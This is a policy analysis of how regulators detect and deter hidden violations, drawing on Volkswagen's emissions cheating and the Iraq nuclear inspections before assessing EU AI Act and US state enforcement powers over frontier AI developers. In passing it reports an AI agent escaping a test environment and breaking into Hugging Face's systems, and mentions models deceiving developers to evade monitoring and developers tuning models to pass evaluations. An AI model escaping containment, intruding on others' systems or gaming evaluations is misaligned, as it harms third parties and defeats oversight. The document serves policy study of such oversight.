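Volkswagen made the official test itself give a false result, whereas Gujarat's auditors falsified readings that someone else could have checked. From the 2009 model year, the company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* states that on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 590,000 cars in the United States had such software. The worldwide number was reportedly 11 million, according to the Congressional Research Service.

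*The Volkswagen Air Pollution Emissions Litigation* recounts that the EPA had a $12 million budget for overseeing compliance with transport rules but never discovered Volkswagen's emissions cheating. Researchers at West Virginia University did, after the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, gave the university $69,000 to measure how well diesel cars met American limits. The council wanted to persuade European legislators that diesel cars could meet equally strict limits. The researchers tested three cars on Californian roads with portable equipment, and two of them, both Volkswagens, emitted more than they should have, according to an account published by the Swiss university EPFL.

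A timeline by the university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019), gives the later dates. The researchers submitted their report on 15 May 2014. In December Volkswagen told the authorities about a voluntary recall. Its engineers did not admit to California's air regulator that the cars contained a defeat device until 3 September 2015, almost sixteen months after the report. The EPA issued its formal notice of violation on 18 September and announced a week later that it would start screening cars for such devices. In November the company admitted that its larger diesel engines had also contained defeat devices since 2009.

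By then the cars had been on sale for more than six years. The deception had begun even earlier, and the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty* describes a "decade-long scheme". More frequent laboratory tests would not have ended it sooner, because the software would have let the cars pass each one. A different kind of measurement, by people the company had not prepared for, exposed the cars.

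In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle claims over the smaller engines, according to the EPA's *Announcements for Volkswagen Violations*. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to three felonies, including obstruction of justice, and agreed to pay $2.8 billion in criminal and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. *VW Diesel Crisis*, a timeline on the website Cars.com, put the total cost at $30 billion that year. An engineer who had cooperated with investigators received 40 months in prison. Six of the eight indicted employees remained outside the United States.

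Even a one in ten chance of losing $30 billion should deter a company from any scheme that earns it less than $3 billion. The people responsible at Volkswagen may have thought the chance of being caught was far smaller. They may also not have known how much the company could lose, since no statute set the total, which built up afterwards from recalls, civil claims and criminal charges under several laws. The case can deter other carmakers, who now know roughly what such a scheme costs, but a penalty that nobody foresaw could not have deterred Volkswagen.

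### Iraq: inspecting what the inspected party declares

Volkswagen submitted its real cars for testing, whereas Iraq hid most of its nuclear programme from inspectors. Iraq is a state, and so a different kind of adversary from a company, but its case remains the classic example of inspectors checking what was declared and missing everything else.

Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, inspected Iraq twice a year. Thorne, who led one of the later missions, writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) that the declared facilities took up little more than a quarter of the Tuwaitha research centre. The press had speculated for years about secret work, but the agency had no hard information.

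In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare any material it could use for nuclear weapons and to admit inspectors. Iraq at first declared that it had none. The first inspection team arrived in May and soon located most of the material that the International Atomic Energy Agency had been monitoring, so the agency's routine inspections had kept track of what they covered. Elsewhere the team found buildings stripped of equipment and signs of burned records. At a second site, Tarmiya, which Iraq said was a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed that the electricity supply was far too large for one.

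The inspectors still could not prove what the sites had been for until intelligence provided the breakthrough. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs, which turned out to be magnets for enriching uranium, near Tuwaitha just after the team had left. Experts who had worked on the American wartime bomb project also studied the team's pictures of Tarmiya.

In June the second team traced the equipment to a military camp. The authorities kept the inspectors out for three days, and when they let them in, the equipment was gone. The team then arrived at another camp without warning. While the guards argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two colleagues drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with the equipment. On 7 July, under pressure from the Security Council, Iraq declared three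 methods of enrichment and nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. In September inspectors seized documents on weapons design in Baghdad, and the Iraqi authorities held them in a car park for days rather than let them leave with the papers. In October Iraq admitted to research on a weapon.

The discoveries in Iraq, and others in North Korea, helped show that the agency was not equipped to detect undeclared activities, according to PNNL, a US national laboratory. A review that began in 1991 led in May 1997 to the Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its existing agreement with the agency. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional Protocol Adopted* explains that the protocol expands the information and access a state must provide. Inspectors who had mainly checked declared material at declared facilities could now also look for signs that a declaration was incomplete.

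States choose whether to accept the Protocol, and those most in need of inspection have the least reason to accept it. By December 2021, 152 states had signed and 138 had put it into effect, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Other states, not the agency, enforce it.

A government dealing with a company on its own territory is in a stronger position than the inspectors in Iraq were. It can require inspections by statute, obtain a search warrant and prosecute anyone who destroys evidence, and the company has no army to block inspectors at the gate for three days. But the inspectors in Iraq had advantages that an AI regulator may lack. The Security Council backed them, intelligence services gave them photographs, and Iraq had just lost a war. Without the war, inspectors might well have continued to visit only a quarter of the Tuwaitha site, twice a year.

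### How far do these cases carry over to AI?

A factory that exceeds its pollution limit usually does so for months or years, so an inspector can catch it on almost any day. A forbidden training run is harder to catch because it happens only once. If an authority visits a data centre three times a year, at random times, and a forbidden run there takes two months, the chance that at least one visit falls within the run is only 42%. The inspector would then still have to recognise what the chips were doing. Logs and the finished model may reveal the run later, but by then the company already has the model.

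Pollution is also easy to remeasure. The Gujarat engineers could return to the same chimney within a couple of weeks, and a university with $69,000 could test a Volkswagen on the road because Volkswagen sold its cars to the public. Outsiders can test a released AI model in a similar way, but they can't test one that a company keeps for its own use, so a chance discovery like the one that exposed Volkswagen is much less likely.

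In other ways AI regulators have an easier task. OSHA must cover millions of workplaces and Gujarat's Board thousands of plants, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models. An authority could inspect all of them, and even keep staff at each one all year. Gujarat's lesson about targeting would then apply to choosing which data centres, teams and records to examine within each company, and to searching for developers that are not on the authority's list.

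There are too few frontier AI developers to compare 409 inspected companies with 409 others, so regulators will have to judge their methods from a few cases. They may also hesitate to use their strongest powers. Cutting off one textile plant in ten did not stop Gujarat's economy, but ordering a leading AI company to shut down its main model would disrupt every business that relies on it. A developer that expects regulators to hesitate will take the threat less seriously, as the plants slightly over Gujarat's limit could.

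AI may differ most from these industries in how much an authority can repair when it discovers a violation late. Regulators approved modifications for many of Volkswagen's cars in 2017 and 2018, but the changes could not undo the pollution already emitted. Inspectors in Iraq arrived before the country had a nuclear weapon and destroyed its enrichment equipment. An authority can order a company to delete a forbidden model that it has kept on its own machines, but no order can recall every copy once someone has published or stolen the weights. A dangerous system could also do lasting harm before anyone outside the company knew it existed. Volkswagen sold its cars for more than six years before it had to confess. An AI developer that stayed hidden for that long could train several generations of models, using each to help train the next.

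## What can authorities demand, inspect and punish under the laws now in force?

Most of the powers that authorities have over AI developers are only months old. In the European Union, the AI Office has been able to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Three American states have laws on frontier AI, but only California's is in force. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, and there is no equivalent federal statute.

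### Documents and access to the model

An EU investigation starts with a request for documents. Article 91 of the AI Act, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), lets the European Commission ask a provider for the documentation that the Act requires it to keep, and for "any additional information" the Commission needs to assess the provider's compliance.

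It is still unclear if that wording allows the Commission to ask whether a provider has other models that the Act covers. If it does, a company with a secret model would have to reveal it, refuse to answer or lie. Refusing and lying are themselves violations, and the Commission may find them easier to prove than the original violation.

The European Commission has told companies that haven't signed the EU's voluntary code of practice on general-purpose models to expect more requests for information, and to provide more detail, than signatories (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Most large developers have signed, though Meta has not. This approach rewards signatories for cooperating, but it also makes a signatory with something to hide less likely to be caught.

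If documents are not enough, the AI Office can examine the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows an evaluation when the provider's answers leave its compliance in doubt, or when the Office wants to investigate large-scale risks from the most advanced models, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Office must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Commission can then request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

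The detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), cover much more than source code. The Commission may ask for the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It may ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, a developer might watch the evaluation and adjust its model to pass, as Volkswagen's software adjusted its cars during emissions tests.

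The Commission can examine a general-purpose AI model more closely than most regulators in any industry can examine a product. But it must first issue a decision that names the components it wants and sets a deadline, so the company knows in advance what the evaluators will see. The power applies to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", so the Commission must already know that the model exists. Evaluations are therefore a poor way to find an undeclared model, though they are well suited to exposing a false safety report because experts can repeat the tests.

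### Corrective measures

According to Christoph, Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider can offer commitments instead. If the Commission accepts them, they become binding and the case ends, much as companies settle competition cases without a formal finding that they broke the law.

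Settlements fix problems quickly, but a company that expects to settle has less to fear from being caught. The Commission's July rules reduce this problem somewhat by letting the Commission reopen a case if the company breaks its commitments or if the decision to close the case was based on incomplete or misleading information.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence points to a violation at first sight. It can keep a model off the market while the investigation continues.

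All these measures apply only in the EU, which limits how much of a violator's gain they can recover. Suppose the invented company from the earlier example, with a turnover of $30 billion, expects a fifth of its $2 billion gain to come from the EU. The Commission imposes the maximum fine of $0.9 billion and removes the model from the EU market before it earns anything there. The company loses $1.3 billion, made up of the fine and $0.4 billion in EU gains, but is still $0.7 billion ahead even though detection was certain.

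According to WSGR Data Advisor, the AI Office has described informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool for assessing compliance, and it turns to its formal powers if those dialogues fail. Providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they placed on the market before August 2025 into compliance. Bloomberg reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI.

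### What it costs to refuse

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines on model providers at 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The cap applies whether a provider breaks its duties under the Act, ignores a corrective measure, refuses a request for information, gives a false or incomplete answer, or withholds access to a model. In each case the provider must have acted intentionally or negligently.

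Article 101 sets no lower ceiling for refusing information or access, although Christoph gives one of 1% or €7.5 million. The Act has a penalty tier of that size elsewhere, which Sorena's online guide *EU AI Act Enforcement* links to misleading information that companies give to national authorities or to the bodies that certify products.

If the ceiling for refusing to answer were 1%, a company hiding a violation that carried a 3% fine could cut its exposure by two-thirds by refusing. Under the actual text, refusing saves it nothing on the fine. It may still refuse if an honest answer would mean losing the model, because the fine can't exceed the ceiling however long the company keeps refusing. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments when it explains how to set an amount, but it only grants the power to impose fines. *Article 75c*, a new provision, covers periodic payments for certain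 AI systems but not for models.

The Act's highest fines, up to 7% of turnover or €35 million according to Sorena, apply to the practices prohibited by Article 5. For the invented company, the maximum would be $2.1 billion. If the company also forfeited its whole gain, a 49% chance of detection would be enough to deter it, compared with 69% under the 3% ceiling. But Article 5 does not prohibit powerful models as such, so these fines would not apply to most of the hidden development that worries people.

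To impose a fine, the Commission must also act within five years of the conduct, or of the day it ended if it was continuing or repeated. This period runs even if the Commission doesn't know about the conduct, which favours companies that can keep it secret. Each investigative step restarts the period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. If a company files a false report in March 2027 and the Commission suspects nothing until April 2032, it is too late for a fine, unless the falsehood counts as continuing conduct. Volkswagen's deception lasted longer than five years, but its sales continued throughout, so under a rule like this one the period would not have started until the sales stopped.

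Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### Can the AI Office enter the building?

Unlike the Commission's competition officials, the AI Office cannot search a company's offices without warning when it supervises general-purpose models. Articles 91 and 92 let it make requests, and the July rules on evaluations give it no power to enter premises.

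The Office does have such a power over certain AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots rather than the models inside them. EU legislators added it in July 2026. *Article 75a*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows officials to enter an operator's business premises in the EU, examine and copy its records, question its staff and seal rooms for as long as the inspection requires. If the operator obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not review whether the inspection is necessary.

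The Office can make these visits unannounced, because Article 75a takes its inspection powers from the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which expressly allows this. The Office must notify the national authority before it arrives, but it doesn't have to inform the company until it carries out the inspection.

The power covers the systems that the Office alone supervises. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, these include systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Office could therefore enter a developer's Dublin premises to investigate its chatbot, but not to investigate the underlying model.

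The boundary may be less strict in practice. The Office may use what it collects for the purposes of the whole Act, including its rules on models, so inspecting a chatbot could produce evidence about the model behind it. A court might object if the chatbot were only a pretext. The power is also of little use against a secret training run that has not yet led to a product, because the Office would have no system to inspect.

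### Three state laws with one template

The American state laws rely much more on what companies choose to report. The AGORA database of AI legislation reproduces California's statute as *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a substantial amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

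All three use the 10^26 threshold and nearly the same definitions. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Counting affiliates prevents a big company from avoiding the revenue threshold by training through a small subsidiary.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
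|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Main duties of large developers | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model; send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | As in California, with a more detailed framework; file a disclosure statement every two years | As in California; file a disclosure statement every year |
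| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it occurred | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
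| Penalty for a missing or false disclosure statement | Not applicable | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |
| Who may sue for the main penalties | Attorney general only | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

New York's statute does not require an audit, though some accounts say it does. A large developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must state in each model report to what extent outside evaluators were involved. Neither duty requires it to hire an auditor. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reads the law the same way in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*. Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an audit, but state officials will receive a redacted copy of the report.

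California and Illinois also protect employees who report violations. New York's law has no such clause.

### Where the state laws leave room to hide

A company that trains a secret model in New York or Illinois could file an accurate disclosure statement without mentioning the model. The statement must give the company's names, its main address and its offices in the state, its major owners and some contact people. The statutes do not require it to list models, training runs or data centres, so it mainly gives the state a list of companies to contact. The penalty for failing to file is $365,000 a year. New York's supervisory office, part of the Department of Financial Services, may add reporting requirements by regulation.

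A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million must report incidents and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the main penalty clause in all three laws applies only to large developers. A well-funded laboratory with no products, and therefore little revenue, could train a frontier model and face none of the penalties in those clauses for concealing an incident.

Even a large developer does not have to report some serious events. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, or if a wider catastrophe follows. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The company decides whether an event meets these criteria, using evidence that the state cannot see.

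A large developer that breaks its own safety framework can face a penalty, so promises it made voluntarily become legal duties. This gives companies a reason to promise less, although they must still address all ten topics on the statutory list and publicly explain any material change to the framework within 30 days.

None of the three laws lets officials enter a developer's premises, test its models or order it to withdraw one. Attorneys general can use other state laws to subpoena documents, but only if they have some reason to suspect a particular company. Even if they win a case, the penalties are small. A developer would have to commit 301 violations under the New York or Illinois schedule before the maximum penalties exceeded the $0.9 billion that the EU could fine the invented company for a single violation.

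These laws can still influence a company that cares about its reputation. Reports published under them also reach readers outside the state, and the law firm DLA Piper sees an emerging national standard in them (*The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). Customers and researchers can compare a company's reports with how its released models behave, but they can't check them against a model the company keeps secret.

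### Federal access and the June withdrawal

The strongest American intervention so far came on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls, rather than any of these statutes, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. An executive order issued in June, by contrast, disclaimed any licensing requirement and called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the federal government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

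In October the legal publication Lawfare called the result a "de facto" licensing system in the title of an article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. No rule requires developers to get permission before releasing a model, as a licence would. But a developer that has watched a competitor lose its best products for 19 days will think carefully before declining a voluntary request.

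A withdrawal can cost far more than a state penalty. If the hypothetical company lost half its revenue for 19 days, it would lose about $780 million, close to the maximum EU fine. The loss would also begin immediately, without preliminary findings or a trial.

The arrangement has two weaknesses as a deterrent to hidden development, though. First, the government could act against Anthropic's models because it knew about them, but a developer with a secret model can choose not to volunteer it. Companies that share a model early may therefore face restrictions that a more secretive rival avoids. Second, the rules are unclear, and a company can adjust its behaviour to a penalty only if it has some idea of what would trigger it. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

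Whether this counts as licensing depends partly on how the term is defined. An ordinary licensing statute would set out what an applicant must show, how long the authority has to decide and how to appeal. If Lawfare's description is right, developers carry much of the burden of a licence without those protections, and the public cannot check whether the government treats them equally.

### What Congress might add

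According to DLA Piper, two federal legislators, one from each party, have released a discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act". It would have large frontier developers hire independent verification organisations to audit them. The federal government would license and supervise these organisations, but developers would not need a licence to train or release a model. The bill was still a draft in July 2026. Virginia has enacted a law requiring state officials to study a similar arrangement.

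Licensing would let the government punish a dishonest auditor by revoking its licence. But the developer would still hire the auditor, as Gujarat's plants did under the old arrangement. An auditor that gets most of its income from one developer may hesitate to report bad news unless the government checks its work often enough to make losing the licence a real risk.

A federal statute could also preempt, or override, the state laws. California's law already provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal agency.

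Even without preemption, all three states would accept compliance with a suitable federal standard in place of some or all of their own rules. California and New York would do so only for incident reporting. Illinois would accept a federal standard in place of its whole Act, but only if that standard requires independent audits at least as strict as its own. A federal law with licensed verifiers might meet that condition. A federal law that only preempted the states would remove the existing duties without adding any way to detect violations.

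Supporters of the present approach can reasonably argue that lawmakers should not rush. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a good argument against writing technical standards into a statute, but a weaker one against inspection, because a power to check whether a company's reports are true does not go out of date when the models change.

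### No routine inspection

No authority on either side of the Atlantic has a legal duty to visit frontier developers regularly. The EU can inspect some AI systems on site when it considers this necessary, but Article 75a sets no minimum number of visits. A developer therefore cannot be sure it will be inspected, and the Office can stop inspecting without breaking a promise. The game theorists' argument for a public commitment to inspect has so far had no effect on these laws.

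The Commission can demand a model's weights and run its own tests. For a declared model, this remote access will often reveal more than a visit to a data centre. But a visit can provide information that access to one model cannot. Inspectors could compare the data centre's records with what the company has declared, ask engineers separately what they have been working on, and secure records before anyone has time to change them. Visits would help most against undeclared work at a declared site.

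Routine inspection would also need a list of sites, which none of the three states requires developers to provide. Illinois's auditors will check only whether a company has met its framework and transparency duties, not search for models it has failed to mention. European inspectors could not visit most of the relevant sites either. Article 75a allows them to enter premises in the EU, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all have their headquarters in the United States, where no frontier AI law gives inspectors the right to enter.

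## Do regulators have the staff, skill and political backing to enforce?

The power to demand a model's weights is of little use without staff who can test the model. In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 employees, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) gives a figure of 36 for the safety unit, which evaluates the most capable models. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, told the European Parliament that the unit had more than 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

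The EU's AI Office may get more staff. In November 2025 it planned to hire another 53 people, according to Bertuzzi's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (2025). In July 2026 the Commission proposed 38 additional posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Zenner and Koomen (2026), in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*, reach a similar figure. They take a ratio of ten staff per supervised company from the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, count 10 to 14 companies that build general-purpose models or process data on a large scale, and arrive at 140. Both numbers are rough, and a ratio designed for checking financial records may be too low for work that includes running experiments, but the safety unit now has only about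 three people per company.

### Money and pay

The AI Office's budget was €46.5 million in 2025, less than half the £100 million with which Britain's AI Security Institute began, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Christoph puts 3% of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. By that estimate, Alphabet takes in as much as the Office's annual budget in less than an hour and a half.

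Low pay is harder to fix than a shortage of posts. Transformer reported that the Office paid salaries of roughly $55,000 to $120,000, while leading developers offered some researchers seven figures. Nationality rules further shrink the pool of people the Office can hire. At least two of its staff moved to the British institute in 2025.

The Office buys expertise to fill the gap. It put out a €9.08 million tender for technical help in six lots, five of which cover particular risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. A group led by the research non-profit FAR.AI won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The group will supply the Office with threat models, tests and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*.

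Contractors can make the Office much better at evaluating models, but only those it can access. The Next Web reports that in the months before August, the Office and its evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Since 2 August, providers must grant such access when the Commission requires it, so access should become less of a problem.

### Authorities with less to work with

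California's developers report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for its work on earthquakes and wildfires. New York's new office is part of the department that supervises banks and insurers. That department's staff know how to examine a company, but the office will need to find people who can assess an AI model.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe California's approach as trusting companies to manage their own risks while public bodies verify their claims. They conclude that the state must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. The state's law so far relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying their claims, since officials have no right to test a model.

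Most of the rules that governments elsewhere have written are not legally binding. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that influence how companies use AI but host no frontier developer. It sorts the provisions of each law, guideline and strategy into four areas: assessing large-scale risks; evaluating models; prohibiting practices and detecting breaches; and reporting incidents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22% of all provisions were in binding law.

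In the jurisdictions studied, almost every body that evaluates models lacks the power to act on what it finds, and only the EU requires developers to submit to evaluation. Four in five of the institutions involved had mandates that predate general-purpose AI. The study is a draft, and its count of provisions gives a minor guideline the same weight as a statute, but its findings on powers don't depend on that count.

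It finds that prohibitions concern what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. This matters for secrecy because, under a ban on use, an authority has little reason to look at a laboratory until somebody outside it has been harmed.

### How long a case takes

The Commission itself also enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and its record there is the best guide to how it will treat AI developers. The largest platforms had to comply from August 2023. Christoph notes that the Commission opened its first proceedings within months but fined nobody in the first year, and argues that platforms took the law more seriously once requests and preliminary findings arrived.

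The European Commission fined the social network X €120 million on 5 December 2025, almost two years after opening proceedings on 18 December 2023, according to *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026). The Commission first requested information from the shopping site AliExpress in November 2023, opened proceedings in March 2024, accepted binding commitments on some points in June 2025, and imposed a €550 million fine in July 2026, according to its list of enforcement actions.

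AliExpress then had until 20 October to submit a plan to fix the problems, after which a board of national regulators had a month to comment and the Commission another month to decide, according to Datalawgy's *DSA tracker #10*. Temu, another shopping site, has gone through the same process. Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026) reports that the Commission fined Temu €200 million and then, in October, backed its plan.

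Other cases are slower. The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 but did not publish its preliminary findings on scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram until 3 December 2026 (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta can still reply before any decision.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. If one of those requests led to a fine as quickly as the first request to AliExpress did, the fine would come in May 2029. Appeals could add years. Zenner and Koomen point out that Google spent more than seven years appealing a €2.4 billion competition fine before losing, and that the conduct it was fined for continued throughout.

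These cases were also easy to detect. Anyone can open Facebook and see a scam advertisement, so the Commission spent its two or three years proving and arguing about something already public. If a developer hid a model, that work would start only after somebody had found it.

### The Irish bottleneck

Enforcement can be weak when it depends on one national authority, as data protection law shows. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the lead authority is the one in the country where a company has its main EU base, which for most large American platforms is Ireland. Zenner and Koomen cite the campaigner Max Schrems's calculation that the Irish regulator dismisses 99.93% of complaints without a substantive decision. The figure is a poor measure of how many violations go unpunished, because complaints vary greatly in merit and Schrems has spent years in litigation over the regulator's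 decisions. By the same account, the regulator has never completed an inquiry into Google, which is stronger evidence of weak enforcement.

The number of fines varies widely between member states. In 2024 the German authorities issued 416 and the Spanish 281, while a dozen member states issued fewer than ten each.

The AI Act avoids this problem for frontier developers by giving the Commission sole charge of general-purpose models. The problem remains for most of the bans in Article 5, which national authorities enforce. Only nine of the 27 member states had officially designated their authorities by early 2026, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap*.

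### Political pressure

Central enforcement has its own weakness, because the Commission also negotiates trade and security with the United States, home to most of the companies it supervises. Zenner and Koomen report that the Commission delayed decisions against Apple and Meta in 2025 after American tariff threats, and that its president, Ursula von der Leyen, personally delayed a prepared fine on Google in early 2026. The Commission had still announced an €890 million fine on Google by July, and President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", as Soares reports.

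Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026) warns that the Commission might go easy on American companies to avoid retaliation, or resist pressure so hard that it punishes them unfairly. It proposes giving some enforcement powers to an independent agency. Zenner and Koomen propose the same, arguing that threats against the Commission would achieve little if it could no longer call off a case.

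Zenner runs the office of Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, according to Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026). Voss has publicly criticised the Commission's enforcement of the AI Act, so Zenner is not a neutral observer. But the delays affect deterrence whether or not the proposed agency is a good idea. A developer that expects its government to intervene will give less weight to a possible fine, even if it is sure the Commission would find the violation.

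### Why regulators start by talking

The AI Office intends to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers, a Commission official told Soares. Most regulators work this way. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, sets out a theory behind this approach, describing enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, the regulator advises and persuades. If a company does not respond, the regulator moves up to warnings, then fines, and finally criminal charges or the loss of a licence. It moves back down when the company cooperates.

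Asking companies to fix problems before penalizing them saves money, since most will do so, and it avoids penalties that would make well-meaning firms defensive. The threat of severe sanctions still matters because it gives companies a reason to comply when first asked.

The AI Office's first months have followed this pattern. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Office sent formal requests to providers in August. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and what the companies had changed. By December the Commission was reportedly preparing formal investigations.

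But the Commission could take these steps only because it knew about the incident. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", The Next Web reports. The pyramid depends on the regulator being able to see whether a company has responded. A company that conceals a model can answer every letter promptly and seem to be among the most cooperative, so the regulator has no reason to move up from the base of the pyramid. The early letters may even prompt the company to tidy its records.

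Settling cases can also undo deterrence. The hypothetical company in the earlier example complies only if it faces at least a 69% chance of paying the fine and losing its gain. Suppose the authority detects 90% of violations but settles a quarter of those cases for commitments that cost the company nothing. The chance of punishment is then 67.5%, so the company breaks the rule.

It would be sensible for regulators to use dialogue for mistakes but treat deliberate concealment as a separate offence and fine it immediately. That requires staff who check some of the providers' answers even when nothing looks wrong. In November, Pour Demain and other organisations asked EU leaders for this kind of capacity, because the strictest duties depend on what providers report about themselves. According to Uuk's summary of their letter, they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing use and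 evaluation results.

Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, expected the EU AI Office to start with safety and security problems common to all providers. That would be an efficient use of about 40 people, but problems that every company shares are the least likely to be secret.

### Making a small staff go further

Industry fees would ease the shortage of money. Large platforms already pay for their own supervision under the Digital Services Act. Zenner and Koomen put the rate at 0.05% of worldwide net income and want similar fees under other digital laws. Net income is an awkward basis for AI, because a developer that spends heavily on data centres may report a loss and pay nothing. If the fee were 0.05% of turnover instead, the invented company would pay $15 million a year on its $30 billion turnover, more than a quarter of the AI Office's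 2025 budget. As long as a statute sets the amount, a company can't reward a lenient regulator by paying more. Higher pay and faster hiring would still need changes to civil service rules.

Governments could also share evaluators. SecureBio (2026), an organisation that tests whether models could help someone misuse biology, belongs to the FAR.AI group and has a contract with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Governments would then not each have to build the same rare expertise, and a developer would have trouble telling two authorities different things about the same model. But a weakness in the shared tests would mislead every government that relied on them.

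A more radical idea is to license private regulators. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the results it wants and developers must buy supervision from a licensed firm that works out how to achieve them. Such firms could pay market salaries and change their methods faster than a legislature can change the law. But with so few frontier developers to supervise, a licensed firm would depend on each client's fees, as an auditor would under the federal draft bill. The government would also need its own experts to check the firm's work.

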